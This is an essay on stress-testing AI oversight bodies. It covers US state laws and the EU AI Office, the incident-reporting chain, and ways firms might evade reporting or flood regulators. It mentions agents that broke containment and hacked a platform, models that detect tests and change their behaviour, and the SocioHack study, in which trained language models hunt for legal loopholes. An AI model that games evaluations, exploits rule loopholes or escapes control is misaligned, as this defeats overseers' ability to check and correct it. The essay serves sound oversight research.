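# Stress-testing AI oversight institutions

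## What it means to test an oversight body

Governments have begun to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems, mostly by making them report, publish and submit to checks. An oversight body is the regulator, government institute, auditor or outside evaluator that does the checking. An oversight mechanism is a procedure that the body relies on, such as a rule that developers must report serious accidents. A stress test is an attempt to find the conditions under which a mechanism fails, and the red team is the group of people or AI systems that play the adversary in the test.

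Testing an oversight institution means checking what would happen after a model did something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer it had no permission to access. The test examines whether anyone at the company would notice, whether the company would have to report the break-in, and whether the official who opened the report would understand it and act. Most AI testing instead examines whether the model would behave dangerously in the first place. When OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold of its AI safety law, the legal test that decides which events a company must report, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A good evaluation of the agents might have exposed the danger beforehand, but it would not have closed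 the gap in the law. A defective oversight mechanism can go unnoticed for years while AI products behave well, because nothing puts it to use.

### The laws as of December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have passed the main laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

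New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, repeats much of California's wording but requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, puts a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services in charge.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

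Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information or access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order a recall, though the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice.

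### The four mechanisms

Incident reporting requires a company to tell an oversight body when something has gone seriously wrong. In California, developers file reports through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Each report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

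Most near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fall outside SB 53's duty to report. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stealing them, or losing control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The only incident reportable without actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

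A bounty program pays outsiders for the problems they find. The sponsor publishes what is in scope and what it will pay, a finder submits evidence, and staff try to reproduce the problem. If they succeed, the sponsor pays the finder, usually more for a more serious flaw. Software companies have bought reports of security holes this way for decades, and some regulators pay informants a share of the fines that their tips produce. Bounties appeal to an oversight body because they reach people who owe the company nothing. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and opens a state hotline to them, but it offers no reward. The AI Office has likewise set up confidential tools for complaints and for whistleblowers.

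Evaluations and audits bring in a skilled outsider to look on the oversight body's behalf. Evaluators put the model through tasks and attacks to learn what it can and will do, while auditors compare the company's conduct with what the law requires or what the company has promised. The laws treat the two differently. California requires a large developer to summarize how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. Illinois goes further with audits. As Morrison Foerster explains, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover material deviations, internal controls, the method used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

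Disclosure rules make a company publish information so that others can hold it to account. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, which must describe, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it secures unreleased weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, normally every three months. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. Statements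 made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. These rules work only if somebody reads the documents and compares them with what the company does.

### How companies get round oversight

A measure tends to lose its value once people have a stake in the result. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975, and it is now called Goodhart's law. A score is informative while it moves with the thing people care about, but once the score is rewarded, the easiest way to raise it may leave that thing unchanged. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco give the example of Volkswagen in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. The company's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. American regulators learned of it in 2015.

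The same thing can happen in AI without anyone intending it. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, so a high score on them might reflect ability or just familiarity. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI is worse than the older cases because models can adapt to a test without human direction, and frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. Their claim that nothing stands between the evaluation and the model's adaptation to it goes too far, since a developer can keep a test out of training. But an oversight body that reads only the final score cannot tell whether the developer did so.

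That points to a wider weakness, which is that oversight bodies depend on information from the companies they scrutinize. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) explain that under SB 53, companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify those claims, so enforcement would have to start from press reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the statute supports this objection, since it gives officials reports to read and a right to sue but no power to inspect a company's premises or records.

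Powers of access would not be enough either, because someone has to be able to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sees a more basic problem in the assumption that an overseer can independently evaluate what it oversees. That assumption held well enough for COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing, because its workings were a trade secret that forced disclosure could have revealed. It holds less well for a model that changes its behavior when it detects a test, even if the overseer has the weights and the training logs. Rost compared six governance arrangements, was the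 only person to rate them, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The sample cannot show whether the weakest arrangements are weak because the AI is so capable or because companies designed them that way.

Regulatory capture is the gradual process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, industries seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the industry for expertise, hope to work there, or hear from it more often than from anyone else. Lobbying over legislation is a related problem that has already affected AI law. Tech companies' lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. But OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August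 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Capture of an agency would be harder to see than either episode, and it is a real concern because the field is small. Of the Carnegie report's writers and advisers, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and another OpenAI. These moves don't prove anything about anyone's judgment, but a test of an oversight body has to allow for them.

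Finally, a company that can choose where to do business can choose the mildest rules. The American state laws leave limited room for this. New York's act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a firm that wants New York customers can't avoid the act by moving its laboratory elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois also define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. This removes one reason to choose among them, but it also means that an event below the threshold in one state will probably be below it in the other two. Developers may still have some choice of rules. California and New York may each designate a federal standard as equivalent to their own reporting rules, and a developer can then follow that standard instead. Illinois allows this only if the federal regime also includes independent audits. Whether developers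 can use this option to avoid stricter rules will depend on how carefully officials judge equivalence.

### Attacking the rules on purpose

In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of computer code. A loophole is a vulnerability, a tax-avoidance scheme is an exploit, and the accountants and lawyers who hunt for loopholes are the hackers. The rules permit the scheme, though the people who wrote them neither foresaw nor wanted it. Software companies expect flaws, hire people to attack a product before release (adversarial testing) and issue patches afterwards, whereas legislatures seldom invite an attack and can take years to fix a loophole.

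The comparison has limits. A computer executes the code it has, but a judge may interpret a statute according to its purpose and close a loophole in the text. Even a flawless statute can fail if the agency responsible for enforcing it doesn't read the reports it receives. A test of oversight therefore has to cover how officials act as well as how the rules are worded.

Red teaming was once broad enough to include testing institutions. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the war games of the Prussian army in the early 19th century, where blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners used the same colors in Cold War simulations, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge its own analysts' assumptions. Computer security adopted the method from the 1980s on. Majumdar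 and colleagues complain that in AI the term has narrowed to mean looking for flaws in a finished model. They want red teams to cover a system's whole life, from the decision to build it to its retirement, and to include lawyers and managers as well as engineers. They also warn that the exercise is only for show if nobody tracks the findings and checks the fixes. Their proposal still centers on the AI system and the organization around it, with the regulator as part of the surroundings, so red teaming the regulator itself would go a step further.

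Gasser and colleagues come closer to taking it. They argue that measurement systems should be governed and scrutinized as continuously as the technology they measure. Their analogy is the Hubble telescope, launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by about two microns. The contractor had tested and passed the mirror using miscalibrated instruments, and there was no effective independent check to reveal the error. For AI, they propose periodic outside reviews of whether a metric still tracks what it should, several evaluators with different incentives to guard against capture, and expiry dates for benchmarks that nobody has revalidated. They add that existing institutions cannot yet work this way. Their proposals would catch a measure that has become unreliable, but testing whether an oversight mechanism still works when a company conceals an incident or misleads an auditor requires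 someone to play that company.

Testing AI oversight bodies is a new practice, and the bodies themselves are new. Two of the three state laws have yet to take effect, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months. California must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year starting January 1, 2027. New York's duty to publish an annual summary begins in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Much of the evidence about how oversight fails under pressure therefore comes from fields where cheating has had longer to develop, such as tax, vehicle emissions, financial auditing and security screening. That evidence does not always apply to AI. An emissions regulator can buy a car and measure its exhaust on an open road, but an oversight body cannot buy a model that a company uses only internally.

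## Stating what the mechanism must achieve and who might defeat it

A test needs a claim that it could prove wrong, and laws rarely supply one. In the opening findings of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate justifies incident reporting by saying that authorities should be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". No observation could show that this aim, as written, had not been met, because it doesn't specify how quickly authorities must be informed, which authorities must be informed, or what they need to know.

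The duty itself is more exact. Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report, counted from when it determines that there has been a critical safety incident or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has. From the purpose and the duty together, a tester can form a falsifiable claim that in at least nine out of ten reportable incidents, a competent official knows what happened and has decided what to do within five days of when the firm has grounds to believe the incident occurred. The tester chooses the five days and the nine in ten, and has to defend both choices.

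Whether the reporting threshold covers every event the authorities need to hear about is a separate claim, and it needs its own test.

### The chain of links

Six things must happen between an incident and a response, and each can be stated as a separate claim. The time limits in the table are illustrative, except for the 72 hours.

| Link | Claim that a test could refute |
|---|---|
| Detect | The firm's staff notice the event within a day |
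| Recognize | Someone who knows the legal definition sees the facts and concludes that the firm must report |
| File | The firm sends a report within 72 hours that an outsider could follow |
| Receive | The report reaches a named official the same day, weekends included |
| Understand | The official can state correctly what happened and how serious it is |
| Act | The office warns, refers or investigates, or records why it did nothing |

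The statute is stricter about some steps in incident reporting than others, and it largely leaves detection to the firm. Large developers' frameworks must cover how they identify incidents, while smaller frontier developers have to report incidents but need not write a framework. Deciding whether an incident is reportable takes legal judgment. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), deception by a model is reportable only if the conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A firm may miss a reportable incident if the engineer who saw the logs hasn't read that definition and never shows them to a lawyer who has.

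The report need only contain a short statement of the facts, and a developer that later learns more "may" amend it, so a thin first report can lawfully remain the only one. The office could fix this without new legislation, since Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that it may consider requiring further information after an incident. Under Section 1422, the office must review developers' reports but has no deadline. It may pass a report to other agencies and must consider telling the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for failing to report. The last step therefore includes a handover between two departments. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury follow a separate route, in which the firm must tell an appropriate authority, possibly the police, within 24 hours. A test that follows only the ordinary route would miss these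 most urgent cases.

If each of the six links works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The state would mishandle or never hear of almost half the incidents. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each link would have to work about 98.3% of the time.

Failures are unlikely to be independent. With every link still at 90%, the overall rate could be anything from 40%, if no incident ever meets two failures, to 90%, if the same tenth of incidents fails at every link. Shared causes push the rate up, since a firm too disorganized to notice an incident would probably have bungled the report as well. But the lost tenth may then all come from one evasive firm, and fixing a single link would save none of those incidents, because they would still fail at the other five. Testers can avoid guessing at the correlation by measuring each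 link only on cases that got through the links before it, because those rates multiply to the true overall figure whether or not failures are correlated. An office that does well on clean, well-written mock reports may do much worse on the reports that firms actually send.

Correlation has the opposite effect on backup channels. If a second channel independently catches 30% of what the first one loses, the overall rate rises from 53% to 67%. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office that receives the firms' reports, so a staff shortage would weaken both channels at once. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions the attorney general's whistleblower portal for tech workers, which is a better backup because a different department runs it.

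### Who might defeat it

The careless firm intends no harm, but nobody reads its alerts over a weekend, or an engineer fixes a problem and tells no one. It fails at the first two steps of the reporting chain, noticing an incident and passing the news on internally. Threats of punishment help least at these steps, because managers who don't know about an incident aren't deciding whether to report it. Testers can easily recreate these conditions by sending a firm's staff an ambiguous alert on a Friday evening.

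Some firms will obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. This is called avoision, and it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such a firm would try to control when the 72-hour clock starts. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memo of December 2025, under which the clock started only at a determination, so a firm could have delayed it by ordering another internal review. The enacted text adds the reasonable-belief trigger, which removes the easiest delay but leaves room to argue about when the facts were sufficient for that belief. The firm could also split the facts among teams, or describe the event as part of an evaluation designed to provoke deception, which the definition excludes. To test for these tactics, independent lawyers can first fix when the duty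 arises, and the red team can then release the facts to the firm's players in installments.

A firm that lies can also delete logs, or report a real incident with the worst part left out. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but somebody has to discover them. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a customer or researcher who knew the truth could not compare it with what the firm told the state. An exercise in which every firm's player is honest will not test whether the office could catch a lie.

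The reporting channel can also be attacked. An outsider with a text generator could send the office hundreds of plausible fake incident reports. If 500 arrive together and one official can assess 20 a day, the last will wait 25 working days. The office "may" set public reports aside, which protects it from the flood but means it misses the genuine tips among them. Someone posing as a developer would do more damage, since the office has to review developers' reports. To check a report from a large developer, the office can call the three named contacts that the developer must give it. A test of flooding should record the delay to real reports and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the office wrongly flags.

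Finally, the oversight body may lack staff or will. Spangler reported that New York announced the first full-time hire for its new office, DIGIT, in September 2026, little more than three months before the duty takes effect. The attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a survey in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, but this is only indirect evidence because the survey concerned the officials who direct states' own use of AI. Money may be less of a problem for DIGIT because the act charges large developers for the office's running costs.

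An office that lacks staff leaves reports unread, while one that lacks the will to act reads and understands them but closes the file without acting. Testers can tell the two apart only if they record times and results separately for each of the last three links.

### When reporting pays

A firm that knows about an incident can compare the cost of reporting with the cost of being caught. Let *p* be the chance that someone exposes an incident the firm has kept quiet about, *F* the fine, *L* the other losses that follow from having concealed it, and *C* the cost of reporting. The firm gains by reporting only if

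*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *C*.

The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Suppose that reporting would cost a firm $5 million in legal work, delays and unwelcome attention, and that exposure would bring the maximum fine plus $40 million in other losses, such as canceled contracts. Reporting is then less expensive than staying silent only if the chance of exposure exceeds 5 ÷ 41, or about 12%. Without the other losses, reporting would cost $4 million more than the fine even if exposure were certain.

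The size of the fine hardly matters in this example. Raising it to the $3 million maximum for later violations lowers the required chance only from 12.2% to 11.6%, while halving the cost of reporting lowers it to 6.1%. The exemption from public-records requests therefore helps here, even though it also helps a developer that lies. The attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, so they add nothing to *F* for smaller ones.

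*L* is easy to overstate. It should include only the losses that concealment adds. If customers would leave over the incident however they learned of it, the loss of their business does not belong in *L*, because reporting would not have prevented it.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, which treats an offender as someone who expects to do better by offending than by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker explains offending by differences in people's costs and benefits, without a special theory of criminal character. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) extends this to people who can turn themselves in. An offender who reports pays a sanction *r* for certain, while one who stays silent pays a larger sanction *s* with probability *p*,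 so offenders report when *r* is no greater than *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, it deters as many offenses as before and saves the cost of investigating those who confess. The saving depends on a credible threat to investigate those who stay silent. For AI developers, that threat could come from auditors, whistleblowers or journalists. A proposed second version of the New York law, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would raise *p* by requiring independent audits.

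The model has several limits. Firms act on their own estimate of the chance of exposure, which may be far from the true one. Polinsky and Shavell list imperfect knowledge of probabilities and sanctions among the complications of enforcement theory, along with corruption and social norms. A firm's interests may also conflict with those of its employees, since an engineer may lose a job over an incident that the company would do well to report. Angelucci and Han model this conflict and find it best to reduce the sanction on an employer who reports its employees, while punishing those employees in full. That rule might suit deliberate wrongdoing, but it could discourage engineers from speaking up about AI accidents. A duty that depends on what a firm knows may also reward the firm for not looking. The formula is most useful for showing which quantities a test has to estimate, and testers can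 do the most to measure *p*.

### Fixing the pass mark

The pass mark is the result that a mechanism must reach before anyone relies on it. Testers need to set it before they see any results, because an agency that has already scored 70% can nearly always explain why that was good enough. They should write down which events count, when timing starts, what counts as a success and who will judge, then file the document with someone outside the agency, such as a legislative auditor. The pass mark needs to limit false alarms as well as misses, since an office that escalated every report would miss nothing but soon exhaust its staff. Some failures, such as losing a report of imminent danger, should disqualify a mechanism by themselves.

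The number of test cases matters as much as the required success rate. If the pass mark is nine successes out of ten, an office whose true success rate is only 80% will still pass about 38% of the time. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, testers need 29 cases in a row without a miss. For 90% success overall, each of the six links must reach 98.3%, and showing that a single link does so takes about 170 cases in a row without a miss. Nobody will stage 170 full rehearsals, so the large samples have to come from tests of single links, which are easier to run, with a few complete runs to check how the links fit together.

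Testers have to judge whether an official has understood a report, because they can't measure understanding by counting. Rost's comparison of AI governance arrangements is a partial model for this. Rost asked the same six questions of every case, published the indicators for each grade from "strong" to "failing", and stated in advance what evidence would count against the paper's claims. But Rost used only one rater. In an oversight test, at least two specialists should separately grade the official's account against the known facts, and the testers should set the passing grade beforehand.

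### Choosing a method

Five kinds of test are available. Lawyers can search the rule's text for loopholes. Researchers can simulate firms and regulators, or pay volunteers to play them in a laboratory game. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try products under temporary or relaxed rules while officials watch. In an exercise, officials and firms talk through an invented crisis or respond to it by carrying out their real tasks. A covert test plants a case, such as an invented incident report, without warning the staff who will handle it.

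| Method | Cost | Realism | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Low | Covers the wording only | While the rule is in draft |
| Game or simulation | Low to moderate | Real choices, artificial stakes | While the rule is in draft |
| Sandbox | High | Real products, but from firms that volunteered | During a trial period |
| Exercise | Moderate | Real officials who know it is a drill | Once the office has staff |
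| Covert test | Moderate, plus legal permission | High for the agency, low for firms | Once the channel is open |

It makes sense to start with the method that could refute the claim with the least effort, and to use more demanding methods only on claims that survive. The choice of method also depends on the adversary. A planted report can reveal an overloaded office, but it can't show whether a firm would lie, because the testers wrote the report. A game can show how people respond to a given *p* and *F*, but not whether anyone in Albany reads the reports that arrive. A rehearsal that runs for the full 72 hours covers all six links, but it also alerts everyone involved to pay attention.

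Timing matters because some faults are much easier to repair early. New York's office can change its form and add reporting requirements by regulation, but only the legislature can fix a bad definition. Searches and games could have begun as soon as the wording was public, while covert tests have to wait for a working channel. In the meantime, the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, can study the notices of cybersecurity incidents it already receives from the firms it regulates. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents, explains that the older rule starts from a very broad idea of an "event", which includes failed attempts to break in. The department's logs could show how long such notices wait before somebody reads them, but they would be a poor guide to whether the new staff can understand a report about a deceptive model.

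## Searching a rule's text for loopholes

A drafter can search a rule for loopholes with only its text, a statement of what the rule should achieve, and a few people willing to think like a firm that wants to avoid complying. The search can show whether the wording covers the right conduct, for example whether a reporting threshold includes every event the authorities need to know about.

### Telling avoision from obedience

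In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for openings for avoision. They counted an example only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent and made economic sense for the firm. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines for breaking the rules can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A firm therefore has reason to escape the Act's duties while staying within the letter of the law.

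Intent is the condition most open to argument. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to promote innovation, and a firm can usually describe its conduct as innovation. Drafters have an advantage over outside critics here, because they can write down each clause's purpose before the search for loopholes begins.

Yew and colleagues sort their examples into three tiers by how the firm lightens its burden. In the first, a firm arranges its product to fall outside the Act's scope, which covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy. For example, a company selling software that rejects job applicants could place a recruiter between the software and the applicants, relabel the rejections as advice, and argue that the software no longer acts independently. Yew and colleagues call this adding a human veneer. Because people tend to rely too heavily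 on automated advice, the recruiter might approve nearly every rejection, leaving applicants no safer. A court might well reject the company's argument, since the Act lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, which suggests that lawmakers expected people to act on them. Drafters who anticipated the argument could have settled the question by adding a sentence to the Act.

The second tier covers exemptions. The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A firm could build a system under the exemption, publish nothing, and ignore it when the data or models ended up in its products. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan, which used a research exemption in the whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

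A firm in the third tier accepts that the Act applies but tries to qualify for a category with lighter duties. General-purpose models face stricter rules if their training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer could train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold, and sell only the latter. It could also spread the training over so many machines that nobody can count the operations. Chrysler did something similar when it designed a small 2001-model car to count as a light truck, which faced looser American environmental rules than a passenger car.

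These examples are hypotheses. No court had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they accept that some of their strategies may prove implausible. Their method is still easy to reuse. For every definition, exemption and threshold, the red team asks what a firm would have to change to avoid the duty, what the change would cost, and whether it would also reduce the danger.

California's SB 53 requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish a safety framework. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its sales to a sister company. But it doesn't include investment, so a laboratory that raised $10 billion and used its best model only internally would not have to publish a framework.

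### Attacking a bill from the enforcer's side

Officials, as well as firms, might misuse a law. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024), a lawyer who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, tested California's SB 1047 by playing two officials with bad motives. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harms".

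In the first scenario, an ambitious prosecutor investigates a software failure in 2030. A faulty update has stopped millions of computers from starting, causing $400 million in damage, and a small contractor had used a large AI model to check the code. The bill set its threshold at $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million qualifies. Three companies were involved, and the prosecutor picks the model's developer because it is the richest and best known. The prosecutor then uses the size of the damage as evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

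The second official wants to stop AI development and can act without waiting for an accident. The bill required developers to submit their safety protocols, so this official opens an investigation into each protocol as soon as it arrives and asks a court to halt work until the investigation ends.

Chilson opposed the bill from the start. An opponent has every reason to search hard for loopholes, but someone else should judge which findings matter. The prosecutor's reading of "comparable" is plausible enough to worry a drafter. Chilson's forecast that the bill would delay new models by three to six months does not follow from either scenario. Chilson also listed other attackers without working through what they would do. One of them, an auditor who satisfies the letter of the law while keeping the client happy, deserves a full scenario now that Illinois will require audits.

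A search for loopholes needs to cover a rule's procedures as carefully as its main duties. In *LegalSim*, a simulation of litigation, AI litigants learned to run up an opponent's costs with demands for evidence and to exploit the court's calendar, all within the rules. A large AI developer could use the same tactics against a small enforcement unit.

Some governments already invite organized criticism of their drafts. *Policy Red Teaming* (2026), by Lammensalo of the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters, describes a procedure called Science Sparring, which the academy developed with Finland's ministries. The UK's Universities Policy Engagement Network lists it among its resources. A ministry identifies a draft that needs scrutiny, and its officials agree with the academy's staff on what to ask. The staff then recruit researchers from several disciplines, who criticize the draft in one or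 two closed workshops of three to six hours. Afterward, the participants check a written summary. Lammensalo reports that the process takes 2 to 12 months and that ten of the twelve ministries have used it. When researchers reviewed a plan for monitoring state research funding, officials changed the weights of some indicators and dropped others.

In a 2025 exercise on the possible collapse of an Atlantic Ocean current, the group mapped the likely effects in elaborate detail, which gave a false impression of precision about something nobody can predict. Lammensalo later thought it would have been better to ask where Finland's preparations assume a stable climate. Reviewers of an AI rule could similarly ask where it assumes that a firm is honest or that a computing figure tracks danger, without trying to guess which firm will cheat. The Finnish procedure is incomplete as a loophole test because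 the researchers examine evidence and assumptions, but nobody has to play a firm that wants to escape the rule. The case for the procedure also relies on uptake and favorable feedback, and nobody has compared policies that went through it with policies that did not.

### SocioHack

Workshops can examine only a few dozen ideas. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in which a language model tries to score as many points as it can under a set of rules. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Models trained this way often learn to collect points without doing what their trainers wanted. The researchers reasoned that regulations, like scoring systems, have measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions,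 so the same habit might lead a model to legal loopholes. They told the model to score well but did not mention loopholes.

The settings come in three sets:

- **Historical (32 settings).** These reconstruct real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed, such as the American rule on share sales by company insiders. Liu and colleagues removed the historical patches and kept them as the answer key.
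- **Synthetic (20).** A language model wrote these around ten known types of loophole, and people checked and refined them.
- **Fictional (20).** These move the synthetic settings to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, without changing the rules' structure.

In each round, the model reads the rule, the patches so far and the scoring scheme, then writes six plans in prose. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates society. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences using fixed instructions and adds up the points. The first model sees neither the list nor the instructions. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. A valid plan earns a reward of 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group. Training then shifts the model toward the plans with higher rewards, and the system writes a new patch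 against each successful exploit. Ten rounds produce 60 plans per setting.

Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of three other ways of using the same 60 plans. In the table, recall is the share of historical patches whose loophole a method found, and precision is the share of its strategies that matched a historical patch.

| Method | How it works | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
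| Best-of-N | Writes all 60 plans at once, without feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| IterPrompt | Sees the new patches each round, but does not learn | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt | Combines and alters its best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Sees the new patches and learns from its scores | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The trained model missed about 39% of the loopholes. Training added only 7.5 percentage points of recall over having the same model write 60 plans in one go, so a drafter with ordinary access to a language model could have found most of these loopholes without training it. The advantage disappeared outside the historical set. EvoPrompt did slightly better than the trained model on the synthetic settings (52.39% against 51.95%), and Best-of-N did much better on the fictional ones (60.60% against 52.10%).

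Gemini also judged which strategies matched which patches, so Liu and colleagues checked its judgments against people's. Two annotators independently labeled 100 pairs of strategies and patches, half of which Gemini had called matches. They agreed with each other on 83 pairs, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini agreed with the final labels on 93 pairs. In three of the seven errors, it called a pair a match when the plan only did what the patch required, and in the other four it missed a real match. In a separate check, people accepted Gemini's translation of plans into actions about 90% of the time.

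The judge may still be too generous to plans that list many tricks. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten historical amendments. It combined hidden-city ticketing (booking a flight with a layover in the intended destination, then skipping the last leg) with hand luggage only, fuel-surcharge comparisons and separate frequent-flyer accounts. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign of skill, but any plan that lists many tricks will match many amendments.

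### Why the patches did not settle anything

In five of the historical settings, Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes. By the end, it had found 64 in the drug-patent setting, where the system had written 58 patches, and 65 in the airline setting, where the system had written 54. Many patches prohibited only what had visibly earned points in the last exploit, so the model wrote plans that followed the patch's wording but used the same underlying mechanism. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

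The patches did have some effect. In most of the five settings the best score came early, and in four the pass rate had dropped to zero by the last round. The number of loopholes kept rising, but the gain from using them fell, and a regulator would care more about the gain. A language model wrote the patches automatically, one exploit at a time, whereas a human drafter can stop and ask what made the exploit possible. This is therefore a better test of hasty amendment than of amendment in general.

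Several other limits affect how far a drafter can rely on SocioHack. A model simulates every outcome, so a plan that scores well might fail against a real regulator, judge or lawyer. Liu and colleagues also built the settings around loopholes that people already knew about, so their recall figure measures how many of these were rediscovered. A drafter with a new bill has no such list to check the results against. About 13% of the distinct strategies in the historical set matched no known patch. Some of these may be real discoveries, but only an expert could tell them from nonsense.

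The model may also have read about the real loopholes during its original training. In the drug-patent setting, its first patches reproduced reforms from 2003 and 2013 in order, and later ones matched proposals that Congress has not enacted. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the search can predict reforms, but a model that remembered articles about drug patents might produce the same sequence. Memory probably doesn't explain everything, since the model also found about half of the planted loopholes in the invented worlds, which had no news stories to remember.

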